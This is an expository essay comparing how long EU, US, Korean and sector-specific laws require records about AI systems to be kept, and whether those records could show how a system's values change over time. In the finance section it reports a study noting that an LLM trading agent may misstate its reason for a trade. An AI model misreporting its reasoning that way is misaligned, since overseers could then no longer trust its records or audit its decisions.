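The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary way for makers of general-purpose AI models to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. A company that does not sign must still document its models under the Act, but it is not bound by the Code's retention periods.

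The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to updating a model's documentation when the relevant facts change and keeping the earlier versions until ten years after the model entered the market. If the same wording had applied to the loan screener, the 2035 test report could not have disappeared in a 2040 update.

The earlier *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which Oliver and Bommasani introduced as leaders of the working group, would have required longer retention because it counted the ten years from the model's withdrawal from the market. If a model enters the market in June 2030 and leaves it in June 2036, the maker would have had to keep earlier versions of its documentation until June 2046 under the draft, but can delete them in June 2040 under the final text.

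The final wording matches Article 18, which may be why the drafters chose it. How much retention time the change removes depends on how long models stay on sale. If a maker replaces a frontier model after 18 months, its records are kept for 18 months less. The loss is larger for a model that a hospital or government office builds into its systems and uses for a decade. Starting the retention period at withdrawal would also have been awkward for some models, because nobody can recall every copy once the weights are freely available online. The Code exempts most free and open-source models from these documentation commitments, but not those that pose systemic risk, the AI Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most advanced models.

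The documentation form in the third draft had questions about design choices, what the training process optimised for, and how and why the company made its main decisions. The recommended length for several of these answers was about 200 words. The sample answer described a model trained on human preferences "to align the model with human values". If companies answered in that style, a reader in 2050 would learn that developers in 2035 had human values in mind, but not which values or whose preferences they used. The form also called for the acceptable use policy, which would at least show what the company prohibited.

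Companies often build on each other's models, which can split the documentation between firms. Under the Code, a firm that fine-tunes a model and becomes the provider of the modified version has to document only its modification. If the original model entered the market in 2031 and the modified version in 2035, the duty to keep the original's old documentation would end in 2041, and the duty for the modification would end in 2045. Between 2041 and 2045, a record of the changes might survive without any description of the original model.

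For models with systemic risk, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires signatories to keep descriptions of the model's architecture, its use in other systems, its evaluations and its safety measures for at least ten years after the model enters the market. Signatories must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and their reasons for choosing some safety practices. These records would be useful to someone studying values, but the chapter puts them in a separate paragraph after the ten-year rule and does not clearly apply the period to them.

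A company must keep records of a serious incident for at least five years from the date of the incident or the date of the document, whichever is later. If a model contributed to unlawful discrimination in March 2035 and the company wrote its analysis in August 2037, it must keep the analysis until August 2042. This is a better starting rule than market entry, because documents about an incident discovered late are still kept for the full five years. The required contents are also unusually concrete. An incident report must include the chain of events, the people harmed, and a root-cause analysis with the model's relevant inputs and outputs.

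Breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights count as serious incidents, so some of these reports should concern values directly. But they cover only failures that somebody noticed and linked to the model. A slow, lawful change in a model's advice would not be reported, even if most people in 2035 would have objected to it.

The same chapter requires signatories to record how and why they change their safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they manage systemic risk. Each record must include a version number and a date, and the signatory must give the EU's AI Office access to the unredacted framework. If companies did the same for the values their systems should follow, a reader could tell whether a company had revised its standard before or after its model changed. The rule applies only to managing systemic risk, so it would not cover a bank's promise to ignore postcodes.

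### Five-year rules in California, New York and Korea

California was the first US state to enact a law of this kind for frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe what it removed and why, and "retain the unredacted information for five years".

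The law doesn't specify when the five years begin. Publication is the most obvious starting point, since the redacted version doesn't exist until then. The company would then have to keep a passage redacted from a January 2035 report until January 2040. The retention rule doesn't cover documents that a company publishes in full, and the law doesn't specify how long superseded versions must stay online. This may matter little, because anyone can copy a public document, and libraries and journalists often do, so the published frameworks could easily outlast the internal files.

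New York at first chose a longer period. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) required large developers to keep the unredacted safety protocol, with the dates of all revisions, for as long as they deployed the model plus five years. For the same period, they had to keep records of the tests and test results used to assess the model, in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the testing procedure. Annex IV does not require that much detail from the loan screener's provider.

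According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, the governor signed this version in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amendment in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment's text (New York State Senate, 2026) replaces the original provisions with California's rule, which requires developers to keep unredacted information for five years but doesn't specify when the five years start. The new transparency section requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, but the amendment removes the duty to keep test records detailed enough to replicate the tests.

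The difference can be large for a model that is used for many years. Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2028, stops selling it in January 2031 and continues to use it internally until January 2034. The original law counted a developer's own use as deployment, except for uses such as training and evaluation, so the developer would have had to keep the records until January 2039. Under the amended law, if the five years start when the developer publishes the report at release, they end in January 2033, a year before the developer stops using the model.

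Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the amendment as a move towards California's law that could make compliance easier for companies working in both states. California had considered a longer rule in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which tied retention of the safety protocol to how long the developer made the model available. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the whole bill in 2024, so the veto is weak evidence that anyone objected to the retention period. An analysis by the California State Assembly calls SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047. Three texts, from the EU, California and New York, tied retention to the time a model remained available or in use, but the rules now in place do not.

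Even the longer American rules would have preserved little about ordinary fairness. Both state laws deal with catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that gave women worse career advice would not meet that definition. The reports must list a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use, which is probably the closest the two laws come to requiring a record of values.

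South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the European approach because it puts duties on companies whose AI has a high impact on people's lives or rights, including systems for hiring and loan screening. For five years, these companies must keep documents showing what they did to make the systems safe and reliable. A Korean file on a loan screener could therefore contain evidence that neither American law requires, but companies must keep it for only half as long as in the EU.

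The EU and US rules compare as follows.

| Record | Holder | Starting event | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical and quality-management documentation, notified-body documents, declaration of conformity (AI Act, Article 18) | Provider of a high-risk system | System enters the market or service | 10 years |
| Copies of the technical documentation, declaration and any certificate (AI Act, Article 22) | EU representative of a non-EU provider | System enters the market or service | 10 years |
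| Copies of the instructions for use, declaration and any certificate (AI Act, Article 23) | Importer | System enters the market or service | 10 years |
| Earlier versions of general-purpose model documentation (Code of Practice) | Model maker that signed the Code | Model enters the market | 10 years |
| Descriptions of architecture, evaluations and safety measures for models with systemic risk (Code of Practice) | Model maker that signed the safety chapter | Model enters the market | At least 10 years |
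| Serious-incident records for models with systemic risk (Code of Practice) | Model maker that signed the safety chapter | Date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later | At least 5 years |
| Unredacted information behind redacted publications (California, SB 53) | Frontier developer | None stated | 5 years |
| Unredacted information behind redacted publications (New York, RAISE Act, from 2027) | Frontier developer | None stated | 5 years |

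## Retention periods in finance, medicine, vehicles, employment and government

Banks, hospitals, carmakers and government departments were following their own record-keeping rules long before laws about AI existed. Those rules can also preserve evidence about the AI systems they use, sometimes for longer than the AI Act would. How the older rules and the AI Act fit together depends on the industry.

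### Where the AI Act gives way to sector law

Under Article 18(3) of the AI Act, a regulated financial institution that is the provider of an AI system, such as a bank that built its own loan screener, keeps its technical documentation with its financial-services records, as it does with its logs. The ten-year period probably still applies, because the paragraph covers where the documentation is kept but not for how long.

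Article 2(2), in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended version, exempts cars, aircraft, trains and ships from both the ten-year documentation rule and the logging articles. Articles 102 to 109 instead require the European Commission to take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new rules for these products. Those requirements include the ability to log events, but the retention periods are in a different part of the Act. A future car regulation could therefore require an AI system to record events without setting how long to keep the records. The exemption depends on the product, so a carmaker that uses AI to hire engineers must still follow the Act for that system.

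Article 2(13), which the EU added in July 2026, covers another group of products, including medical devices and lifts. For these products, the Commission may limit both the ten-year documentation rule and the provider's logging duties. It may do so only where product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the duty in question, and the overall level of protection does not fall. Neither condition is about preserving evidence for later readers. The Commission could easily justify relying on medical-device law for documentation, because that law already has the longer period. Limiting the logging duties would be harder to justify, because that law has no general rule on keeping a record of what a device did in use.

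### Finance

Suppose an American brokerage lets an AI agent buy shares for a customer on 14 March 2035. The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 17a-4, eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, sets the minimum time the brokerage must keep records of that purchase. A companion rule, eCFR's *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, defines most of those records. The brokerage must keep its note of the order for three years, until March 2038, and its daily record of trades for six, until March 2041. It must also keep its business communications, including internal ones, for three years. The rule does not mention messages that one AI agent sends to another, so a brokerage could argue that it must keep them or that it need not.

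Some periods under Rule 17a-4 start much later. The brokerage must keep records of an account's terms until six years after the customer closes the account, so if the customer closes it in 2046, the brokerage must keep those records until 2052. It must keep the documentation of certain risk controls until three years after it stops using them. If it used a control from 2030 to 2046, it would have to keep the documentation until 2049.

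The brokerage must also keep its minute books for as long as it or any successor exists. If the board debated in 2035 whether the agent should favour the customer's interests over the firm's commission, the minutes could still exist in 2050. They might be better evidence of what the firm valued than its trading records, though boards do not usually discuss individual systems in much detail.

One provision of the rule deals with systems that change. Brokerages produce reports to look for unusual activity in customer accounts and must keep them for 18 months. They may instead recreate a report on request, but if the computer system has changed too much for that, they must be able to supply the parameters that produced the original. An examiner can use those parameters to find out what the system treated as suspicious at the time. The same information about an AI agent would be valuable to a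 reader in 2050, long after an 18-month duty to keep it had ended.

In the EU, investment firms must keep data on their orders and transactions for five years under the rules that accompany MiFID II, the main EU law on investment services. Trading venues must keep order data for at least as long. The Financial Conduct Authority's UK version of the standard for venues (FCA 2019) requires them to record which person or computer algorithm at the member firm was responsible for each investment decision. A reader could use this field to separate algorithms' decisions from people's, and perhaps to compare them, but it does not show why an algorithm made a decision.

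A separate regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), requires firms that trade by algorithm to record when each material change to their trading software was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it. The article containing this requirement does not say how long firms must keep these records. They would still be among the more useful records in finance for studying drift, because they connect a change in behaviour to a date and a responsible person.

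Rules like these were written for conventional software and fit AI agents badly. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind them: that someone has written down the logic of a decision, that the system's state is the same as the firm's books, and that an approved version makes the same decision when given the same inputs. An agent built on a large language model can break all three. It may misstate its reason for a trade, carry beliefs in its memory from one session to the next, and decide differently on identical inputs. The vendor may also update the model without the brokerage making any change.

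In their fictional example, an agent reads a falsified headline about a chipmaker and stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. It buys 2,000 shares two days later and another 1,000 two days after that. The order records would show both purchases but not that the same false belief led to both. To establish that, a reviewer would need the headline and when it arrived, the contents of the agent's memory, the model version and any human approval. Ren and colleagues found no study of trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. They surveyed research, so some brokerages may record more in practice. However, Rule 17a-4 does not list an agent's memory or prompts among the records to keep.

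Rule 17a-4 has stronger requirements for authenticity. It requires an electronic recordkeeping system either to keep a time-stamped history of every change and deletion or to store records in a form that nobody can overwrite. An American broker's sparse record of an AI trade may therefore be more trustworthy than a much fuller log kept in an ordinary database, which the AI Act allows.

### Medical devices

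The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to keep a device's technical documentation, declaration of conformity and certificates for at least ten years after the last device covered by that declaration enters the market. For implants, the minimum is fifteen years.

Suppose a company sells hospitals software that reads brain scans and flags likely strokes. It sells the first copy in January 2035 and the last in December 2041. If the system entered the market with the first sale, the AI Act's ten-year retention period ends in January 2045. Medical-device law counts from the last sale, so the company must keep the file until at least December 2051. This also avoids much of the uncertainty about when software enters the market, because each further sale under the same declaration extends the period. But if the company issues a new declaration for a revised version in 2037 and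 stops selling the old one, it must keep the old version's file only until 2047.

If the product in the same example were an implant, such as a brain stimulator that uses AI to adjust its pulses, the company would have to keep the file until December 2056. Even if the company had sold only one batch, in January 2035, it would have to keep the file until January 2050. Few other product rules would cover a fifteen-year interval without later sales.

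The two laws will often apply to a single file. For a high-risk system in such a product, Article 11(2) of the AI Act requires one set of technical documentation containing the information that both laws require. After ten years, a manufacturer could try to delete the parts that only the AI Act required, but keeping the whole file would be simpler and safer.

This file can contain good evidence about values. Stroke software that flags more scans will miss fewer strokes but send more healthy people for further tests. Medical-device law requires an analysis of benefits and risks, which should show how the manufacturer set that balance in 2035. It also requires the technical documentation to include reports from monitoring after sale, whereas the AI Act's list includes only the monitoring plan. If the software had started to miss more strokes in older women by 2039, those reports might show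 it.

The documentation does not show how the software handled each patient. The hospital's event log would show that, but under the AI Act the hospital may be free to delete it after six months. A patient's medical file usually lasts longer. German doctors, for example, must record medically important findings and treatments in the file and keep it for ten years after treatment ends. The file should therefore show that a patient received a clot-dissolving drug, but it may not show that the doctor gave the drug against the software's recommendation. A reader would want to see such cases to judge how much authority people kept.

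### Vehicles

Section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, 1909, as amended in May 2026) applies to cars that can drive themselves for a time but need a driver ready to take over. The car must store its position and the time whenever control passes between driver and system, the system prompts the driver to take over, or a technical fault occurs. These data must be deleted after six months, whereas the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months.

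Six months is therefore a maximum. It may also be a minimum. In *Ein Treuhandmodell für Autodaten?*, an article on who should hold car data, Hoeren (2018) interprets the section as forbidding earlier deletion, which would leave the holder almost no choice about when to delete the data.

An accident extends the period to three years. The longer period applies to events covered by section 7, which in the English translation of the *Road Traffic Act* means that the operation of a vehicle has caused death, injury or damage to property. For example, if a car returns control to its driver on 14 March 2035 and nothing happens, the entry is deleted in September 2035. The entry would be kept until March 2038 if the car hit a cyclist a few seconds later.

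This is a sensible way to protect evidence for a claim, but it distorts any later picture of how the cars behaved. Suppose a model of car makes 10,000 handovers in a month and three end in collisions. A year later only the records of those three are left, so nobody can use the stored data to work out how often handovers went wrong or whether the rate was rising. Section 63a allows anonymised accident data to go to third parties for accident research and sets no separate deletion date for their copies, but there is no similar provision for the 9,997 uneventful handovers.

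The record also shows only whether the person or the system was driving, not what caused a crash, according to *Investigating Accidents Involving Highly Automated Vehicles* by Kreutner, Lauterwasser and Gwehenberger, three engineers at the insurer Allianz. To establish the cause, they want an event data recorder, which captures the seconds around an impact. They warn that the American standard for such recorders is a poor model because the trigger is a sudden change in speed of roughly 8 km/h. A car that hits a pedestrian or cyclist in a town seldom slows down that abruptly, even when the person dies, so a recorder built to that standard would miss many of the cases that matter most for judging how a system treats people outside the car.

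There may be few section 63a records to study. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste), says Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced in early 2026 that they would drop these systems from their range because of high costs and low demand.

Driverless vehicles, such as robotaxis, produce much more data. Section 1g requires the vehicle's holder to store 13 kinds, including position, speed, software version, weather and commands from outside. The holder must store them when, for example, a human supervisor intervenes, the vehicle has an accident or near miss, or it swerves unexpectedly. The law firm CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* says holders must, and may only, store this data.

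The same Act contains something close to a statement of values. Section 1e requires a driverless vehicle's accident-avoidance system to give the protection of human life the highest priority. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering someone, the system must not weigh people's lives by personal characteristics. As CMS points out, the Act does not explicitly rule out comparing numbers of people. A reader in 2050 could compare the vehicle's behaviour against a clear, dated text, but the 13 kinds of data do not expressly include what the vehicle detected around it. The data could show that the vehicle swerved left at 48 km/h under a certain software version, but not that a child was on one side and an elderly man on the other.

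Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority may collect this data to monitor safety. It must delete its copy once it no longer needs it, and at the latest three years after the vehicle goes out of service. Data from March 2035 on a robotaxi that ran until June 2047 could be kept until June 2050 if the authority still needed it. The authority may also give non-personal data to universities for research on automation and accidents, and the subsection allowing this sets no deletion date for the universities. This is probably the best route in the Act for keeping such data beyond fifteen years, provided that someone at a university wants it.

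EU aviation rules require an airline to preserve the original flight-recorder data for 60 days after an accident or serious incident, or until investigators direct otherwise. Recorders can overwrite the data from ordinary flights.

### Employment

California has one of the most useful employment rules for studying how automated employment decisions were made. Since October 2025, regulations from the state's Civil Rights Council have required employers to keep "automated-decision system data" for four years. This covers the system's inputs and outputs, and any data used to develop or customise the system for that employer. Employers must also keep their selection criteria.

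The four years start when someone creates the record or when the employer takes the personnel action, whichever is later. Suppose a company tunes a promotion system in January 2034 on its own past ratings and uses it to deny an employee a promotion on 20 April 2035. The company must keep the employee's score, the inputs behind it and the tuning data until at least 20 April 2039. If the employee files a complaint, the company must keep the relevant records until the case is over.

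A reader with the tuning data could discover that the company's past managers had rated part-time workers lower and that the system had learned from those ratings. The AI Act requires only a description of such data. California's rule still does not preserve the vendor's general training data or the model, so nobody could use these records alone to check how much a particular rating had affected the score.

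The state's privacy regulator has a different rule for the risk assessments businesses must write before using automated technology for significant decisions, including those about jobs. A business must keep the original and every updated version for as long as the processing continues or for five years after completing the assessment, whichever is later. If the company finished an assessment in January 2035 and used the system until March 2044, it would have to keep the first version for just over nine years. It could then compare its early reasons for using the system with its later ones, unlike a provider that kept only its current file under the AI Act.

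Article 2(11) of the AI Act allows the EU and its member states to keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better than the Act does. A member state could therefore require, for example, that employers keep a hiring system's logs for ten years, although it would still have to reconcile that period with data-protection law.

### Public archives

Archivists decide how long to keep a government record partly by judging its value, a process called appraisal. Guidance updated by the National Archives of Australia in September 2026 applies the same test to AI. If an official uses an AI assistant to write a routine financial report, the report has the same retention period as one written without AI.

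The guidance generally treats logs of prompts and responses as low value and sets no fixed retention period for them. An agency may destroy them when it no longer needs them, after giving staff time to save anything important, but it should keep prompts that help explain a significant document or decision. Deleting the rest is useful because large volumes of chat cost money to store, expose sensitive information and slow down freedom-of-information requests.

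The guidance is much stricter about AI that makes decisions or materially informs them. The agency may have to keep individual outputs, inputs, source data, instructions and audit logs, as well as records of the system's design, testing, configuration and decision criteria. The more an agency relies on the system, the more supporting evidence it should keep. If the technology makes such evidence hard to capture, the agency should reconsider whether the system is suitable. These records include almost everything a later reader would want except the model itself, but the guidance leaves much to the agency's judgement.

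A department might use AI to recommend whether to grant disability payments. Each recommendation in 2035 should leave a record, kept for the period that already applies to that kind of payment decision. If that period is seven years after the payments end, the records of someone who receives them until 2045 would last until 2052, while those of someone whose payments stopped in 2036 could be deleted in 2043. The surviving records would then overrepresent people whom the system had treated favourably.

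Appraisal can also undervalue records that matter only in bulk. One request to soften the wording of a refusal letter has little value, but 200,000 such requests could show how officials' attitudes to claimants changed over a decade. An archivist who judged each log by its usefulness to the agency would probably allow all of them to be destroyed. AI agents, which plan and act with some independence, add to the problem. The National Archives of Australia sees a greater need to keep evidence of their actions and instructions but has not yet issued specific guidance on them.

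Even records that survive may not be open in time for a fifteen-year check. Under Australia's Archives Act, most government records enter the open period 20 years after the end of the year they were created, so a record from 2035 would enter it in January 2056. Researchers would normally need special permission to use that record in 2050.

### Rules that already run for decades

Some laws outside AI require much longer retention. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation requires the sponsor and the investigator to keep the trial master file, the main set of documents about a trial, for at least 25 years after the trial ends. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to keep records of workers' exposure to toxic substances for at least 30 years, and generally to keep workers' medical records for the length of employment plus 30 years. The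 EU's directive on carcinogens at work requires some records to be kept for 40 years after exposure ends.

OSHA chose such a long retention period for workplace records because the harm can take decades to appear. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos, typically develops 20 to 50 years after exposure. A worker who breathed in asbestos in 1985 and fell ill in 2020 would need records from 1985, but a six-year rule would have let the employer destroy them in 1991.

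Late harm is also a good reason to keep clinical-trial files, although the regulation emphasises that authorities need to supervise a trial after it has ended. Medicines can cause harm many years after they are taken. In 1971 doctors linked diethylstilbestrol, a hormone that pregnant women had taken in earlier decades, to a rare cancer in their daughters, most of whom were by then in their teens or early twenties.

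These laws also deal with practical problems that the AI Act leaves open. A trial sponsor must name the people responsible for its archive and use storage media that keep the file complete and legible for the full period. If ownership of the file changes, the new owner takes over the duty. An American employer that closes must transfer its exposure records to any successor. OSHA's rule also limits the volume of records by letting an employer discard laboratory worksheets after one year if it keeps the results, the sampling method and a summary of the other background data for 30 years.

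The comparison with AI works best for harm to an identifiable person. Someone rejected by a biased system in 2035 might learn of the bias only in 2048, much as a worker learns of a disease years after exposure, and would need the old records to prove it. The comparison fits less well for a gradual change in how a system treats everyone, because there may be no single victim and no moment of diagnosis. Exposure rules also apply to hazards that regulators can identify and employers can measure, such as asbestos in the air, and there is no equally settled way to measure a system's values.

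### Records of decisions and records of people

A record can be kept for decades and still be of little use for studying AI. If an AI system controlled a factory's ventilation, the exposure file would show how much dust a worker breathed in on 14 March 2035, but not that the system had reduced the airflow to save electricity. A trial master file can be more informative because it holds the protocol, the consent forms and the ethics committee's approval, so a reader can compare what the researchers did with a standard recorded at a known date. If an AI system helped to select patients, the protocol should describe its role, but the file need not contain enough to reconstruct each selection.

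The table compares the main rules by what their records would show about an AI system's decisions.

| Record | Starting event | Length | What it shows about an AI decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| US broker's order records and communications (SEC Rule 17a-4) | None stated; normally creation | At least 3 years | The transaction; reasons only if someone wrote them in a message |
| US broker's risk-control documentation (SEC Rule 17a-4) | End of the control's use | At least 3 years | Limits on the system, but not individual decisions |
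| EU investment firm's order data | Submission of the order | 5 years | The transaction and which algorithm was responsible |
| EU medical-device documentation | Last device enters the market | At least 10 years; 15 for implants | Design, trade-offs and monitoring results, but not individual patients |
| German handover data (section 63a) | Storage of the data | Deletion after 6 months; after 3 years if there was an accident | Who was driving, but not why the system acted |
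| German authority's copy of driverless-vehicle data (section 1g) | Vehicle goes out of service | At most 3 years, or less if no longer needed | The vehicle's movements and software version, but not its reasons |
| California employer's automated-decision data | Creation or personnel action, whichever is later | At least 4 years | Inputs, outputs and the employer's tuning data |
| Australian government AI decision records | Depends on the type of decision | Set by appraisal | Potentially inputs, criteria, configuration and outputs |
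| EU clinical-trial master file | End of the trial | At least 25 years | The standards for the trial, and the AI system's role if the protocol describes it |
| US workplace-exposure records | None stated; normally creation | At least 30 years | The worker's exposure only |

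## Why the periods end when they do

American employers must keep exposure records for 30 years because some diseases take that long to appear. The EU AI Act's ten-year period follows a more general rule. The European Union's *Preparing technical documentation*, a guidance page for manufacturers, gives ten years from market entry as the normal period for keeping a product's technical file, unless the law on that product sets a different one.

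### Records for inspectors and injured people

A record is most useful while somebody can still act on it. An inspector who finds a fault in a loan screener can make the company correct or withdraw it, but that only helps while banks still use it. People investigating an accident mostly need logs from the hours or days before it. After ten years the company will probably have replaced the system several times, and the engineers who could explain the file may have left. For market surveillance, ten years is ample unless a product stays in use longer.

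Injured people may need evidence for longer. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, entitles people harmed by a defective product to compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that enter the market from that date. It treats software as a product, so the provider of an AI system can be liable just as a brake manufacturer can.

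The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives a person three years to sue from when they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. But the right to compensation expires ten years after the product enters the market, or after 25 years if an injury emerges too slowly for the person to sue within ten. The recitals, which set out the law's reasons, justify this expiry on the ground that products age and safety standards rise, so it would be unreasonable to hold manufacturers liable forever.

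Suppose a company puts an AI system that plans radiotherapy on the market on 1 March 2035 and sells the last copy in March 2038. In 2036, a hospital's copy, bought on the first day of sales, gives a patient's healthy tissue too much radiation. She develops a second cancer in 2052. She can sue as late as March 2060, if she does so within three years of learning the cause. But the AI Act required the company to keep its file only until March 2045, and medical-device law, which counts from the last sale, only until March 2048. The company could lawfully have destroyed the design documents four years before her diagnosis.

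The AI Act's documentation period and the directive's expiry period for ordinary injuries are both ten years from market entry. Lawmakers may have matched them so that the evidence would last as long as the claims, though neither law gives that as a reason, or they may have copied the usual product rule. The EU has not always matched the two periods. Under its older medical-device directive, which the Johner Institute quotes, manufacturers had to keep documents for five years after making the last product, or fifteen for implants, while liability already expired after ten. For machinery, guidance from HSENI, Northern Ireland's health and safety regulator, gives a documentation period of at least ten years from the last production.

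### When the liability period restarts

A substantial modification starts a new expiry period, because the directive treats the modified product as essentially new. If the company substantially modifies the radiotherapy system in June 2041, people can bring ordinary claims about the modified version until June 2051 and claims for slow injuries until June 2066. Smaller updates don't change the original period.

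The recitals apply the same principle to AI systems that continue to learn after sale. If learning amounts to a substantial modification, the new period starts when that modification actually happens. That date could be hard to identify. If the system's typical dose rises by 0.3 percent a month as it learns from hospitals' treatment plans, the dose is 11 percent higher after three years, but no single month is clearly the date of the modification. A court would want evidence from the whole three years, but the AI Act may let the company delete each log entry after six months.

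The company could also argue that the period never restarted. The directive takes its definition of substantial modification from product-safety law where that law has one, and under the AI Act planned changes don't count. A provider that planned for continuous learning might therefore face a shorter period of liability than one that made the same change without planning it.

### Disclosure, and the risk of having no file

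Injured people seldom have the technical evidence. Under the directive, once a claimant presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, the court can require the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may also have to compile new documents from what it holds. If it fails to disclose, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut this. The recitals describe the presumption as an incentive to disclose. They extend it to products that lack the logging capability required by law, but do not mention products that log properly but whose owners then delete the logs.

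This gives companies a reason to keep records, but the reason is probably weaker after the legal retention period ends. A provider that destroyed the radiotherapy file in 2048 could argue that it had nothing at its disposal and so had not failed to disclose anything. It might even prefer to have no file if the file showed that its engineers knew about the excess radiation.

Destroying the file would still be risky. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, the patient could rely on a separate presumption by showing that a defect or a causal link was likely. The company might then need its 2035 test reports to defend itself, for example to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A cautious company would keep the file for 25 years. Product Law Perspective, a legal publication, calls the longer period a critical consideration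 for document retention policies. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service already gives similar advice about some hospital pharmacy records. The manufacturing rules require pharmacies to keep these for five years, but the service says pharmacies should consider keeping them longer because of consumer liability law.

For the loan screener, the directive provides almost no such incentive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. According to its recitals, discrimination, privacy infringements and purely economic losses are not by themselves grounds for a claim under it. An applicant the screener refused because of their postcode would have to rely on other laws, which have their own time limits.

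The 25-year period weakens the argument that records are of little use after a decade. Lawmakers accepted that ten years is too short for harm that emerges slowly, but they made the exception only for physical and psychological injury. A gradual change in how lenders treat a district could take as long to notice.

### Privacy and the right to erasure

Privacy is the best reason for deleting event logs. The entry for application 88213 contains the applicant's income, debts and postcode. Once the bank has decided the application and the time for complaints has passed, the entry does little for the applicant, but it could still embarrass them or help a fraudster. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, states the principle in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*: "You don't retain the data for longer than you need it for."

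The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) turns this into the storage limitation rule (Article 5) and a right to erasure (Article 17). People can have their data erased when, for example, the organisation no longer needs it for its original purpose, or when they withdraw the consent its use depended on. But the organisation can refuse if another law obliges it to keep the data, or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

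It is unclear how this fits with the AI Act's six-month minimum. Suppose an applicant asks the software company to erase a log entry after three months. The legal duty to keep logs would normally let the company refuse, but Article 19 makes that duty subject to data-protection law, and Article 2(7), in Osborne Clarke's text, leaves the GDPR unaffected. The most workable reading is that the company keeps the entry for six months unless a specific data-protection rule requires earlier deletion. After six months, the company needs another purpose for keeping it.

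The most sensitive data can also be the most useful for a check of values. To test whether a system treats ethnic groups equally, the tester has to know people's ethnicity. The AI Act's original Article 10(5), which the 2026 amendment replaced with a new Article 4a, let providers use such data to find and correct bias if they had no adequate alternative. They had to delete the data once they had corrected the bias or the data's retention period had ended, whichever came first. A later reader would have the provider's account of the correction but could not repeat the test.

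### The exemption for archives, research and statistics

The exception to storage limitation for public-interest archiving and research also covers statistics, but it applies only if an organisation keeps the data solely for these purposes. The right to erasure also does not apply if using it would make one of these purposes impossible or seriously impair it. Article 89 requires safeguards, such as pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes and keeping the key separately. If researchers can do their work with data that no longer identify anyone, they must use such data.

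A bank could not keep an old log just by calling it an archive. Archiving in the public interest mainly means work by bodies with a legal duty to preserve records of lasting value, and the research exemption requires a genuine research purpose. An archive or university would have to ask for the log before it was deleted, which Germany's six-month deletion rule makes difficult for car handover data.

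Privacy is a much weaker objection to keeping a small pseudonymised sample than to keeping every record. Suppose the bank receives 200,000 loan applications in 2035 and refuses 30 percent. From a random sample of 10,000, a reader in 2050 could estimate the refusal rate to within about 0.9 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, and the archive would hold nothing about the other 190,000 applicants. But if only 100 of the sampled applications came from a particular district, the margin for that district would be about nine points, enough to hide a real difference in treatment. The sample would also normally count as personal data, since an unusual combination of income, debts and district can identify someone even when their name has been removed.

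### The ChatGPT preservation order

In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing the company for copyright infringement. Among other things, they allege that people use ChatGPT to read their articles without paying. OpenAI normally erases chats within 30 days after users delete them, and the publishers feared that the company was erasing evidence.

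In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order wholesale preservation, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the deleted chats. The publishers tried again in May, this time with a letter suggesting that the volume of deleted chats was significant. OpenAI still had not said whether it would preserve them without an order. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) directed the company to keep and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

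According to OpenAI's chief operating officer, in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and most business use of OpenAI's models through its programming interface. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, or business customers whose contracts prevent OpenAI from storing any of their data.

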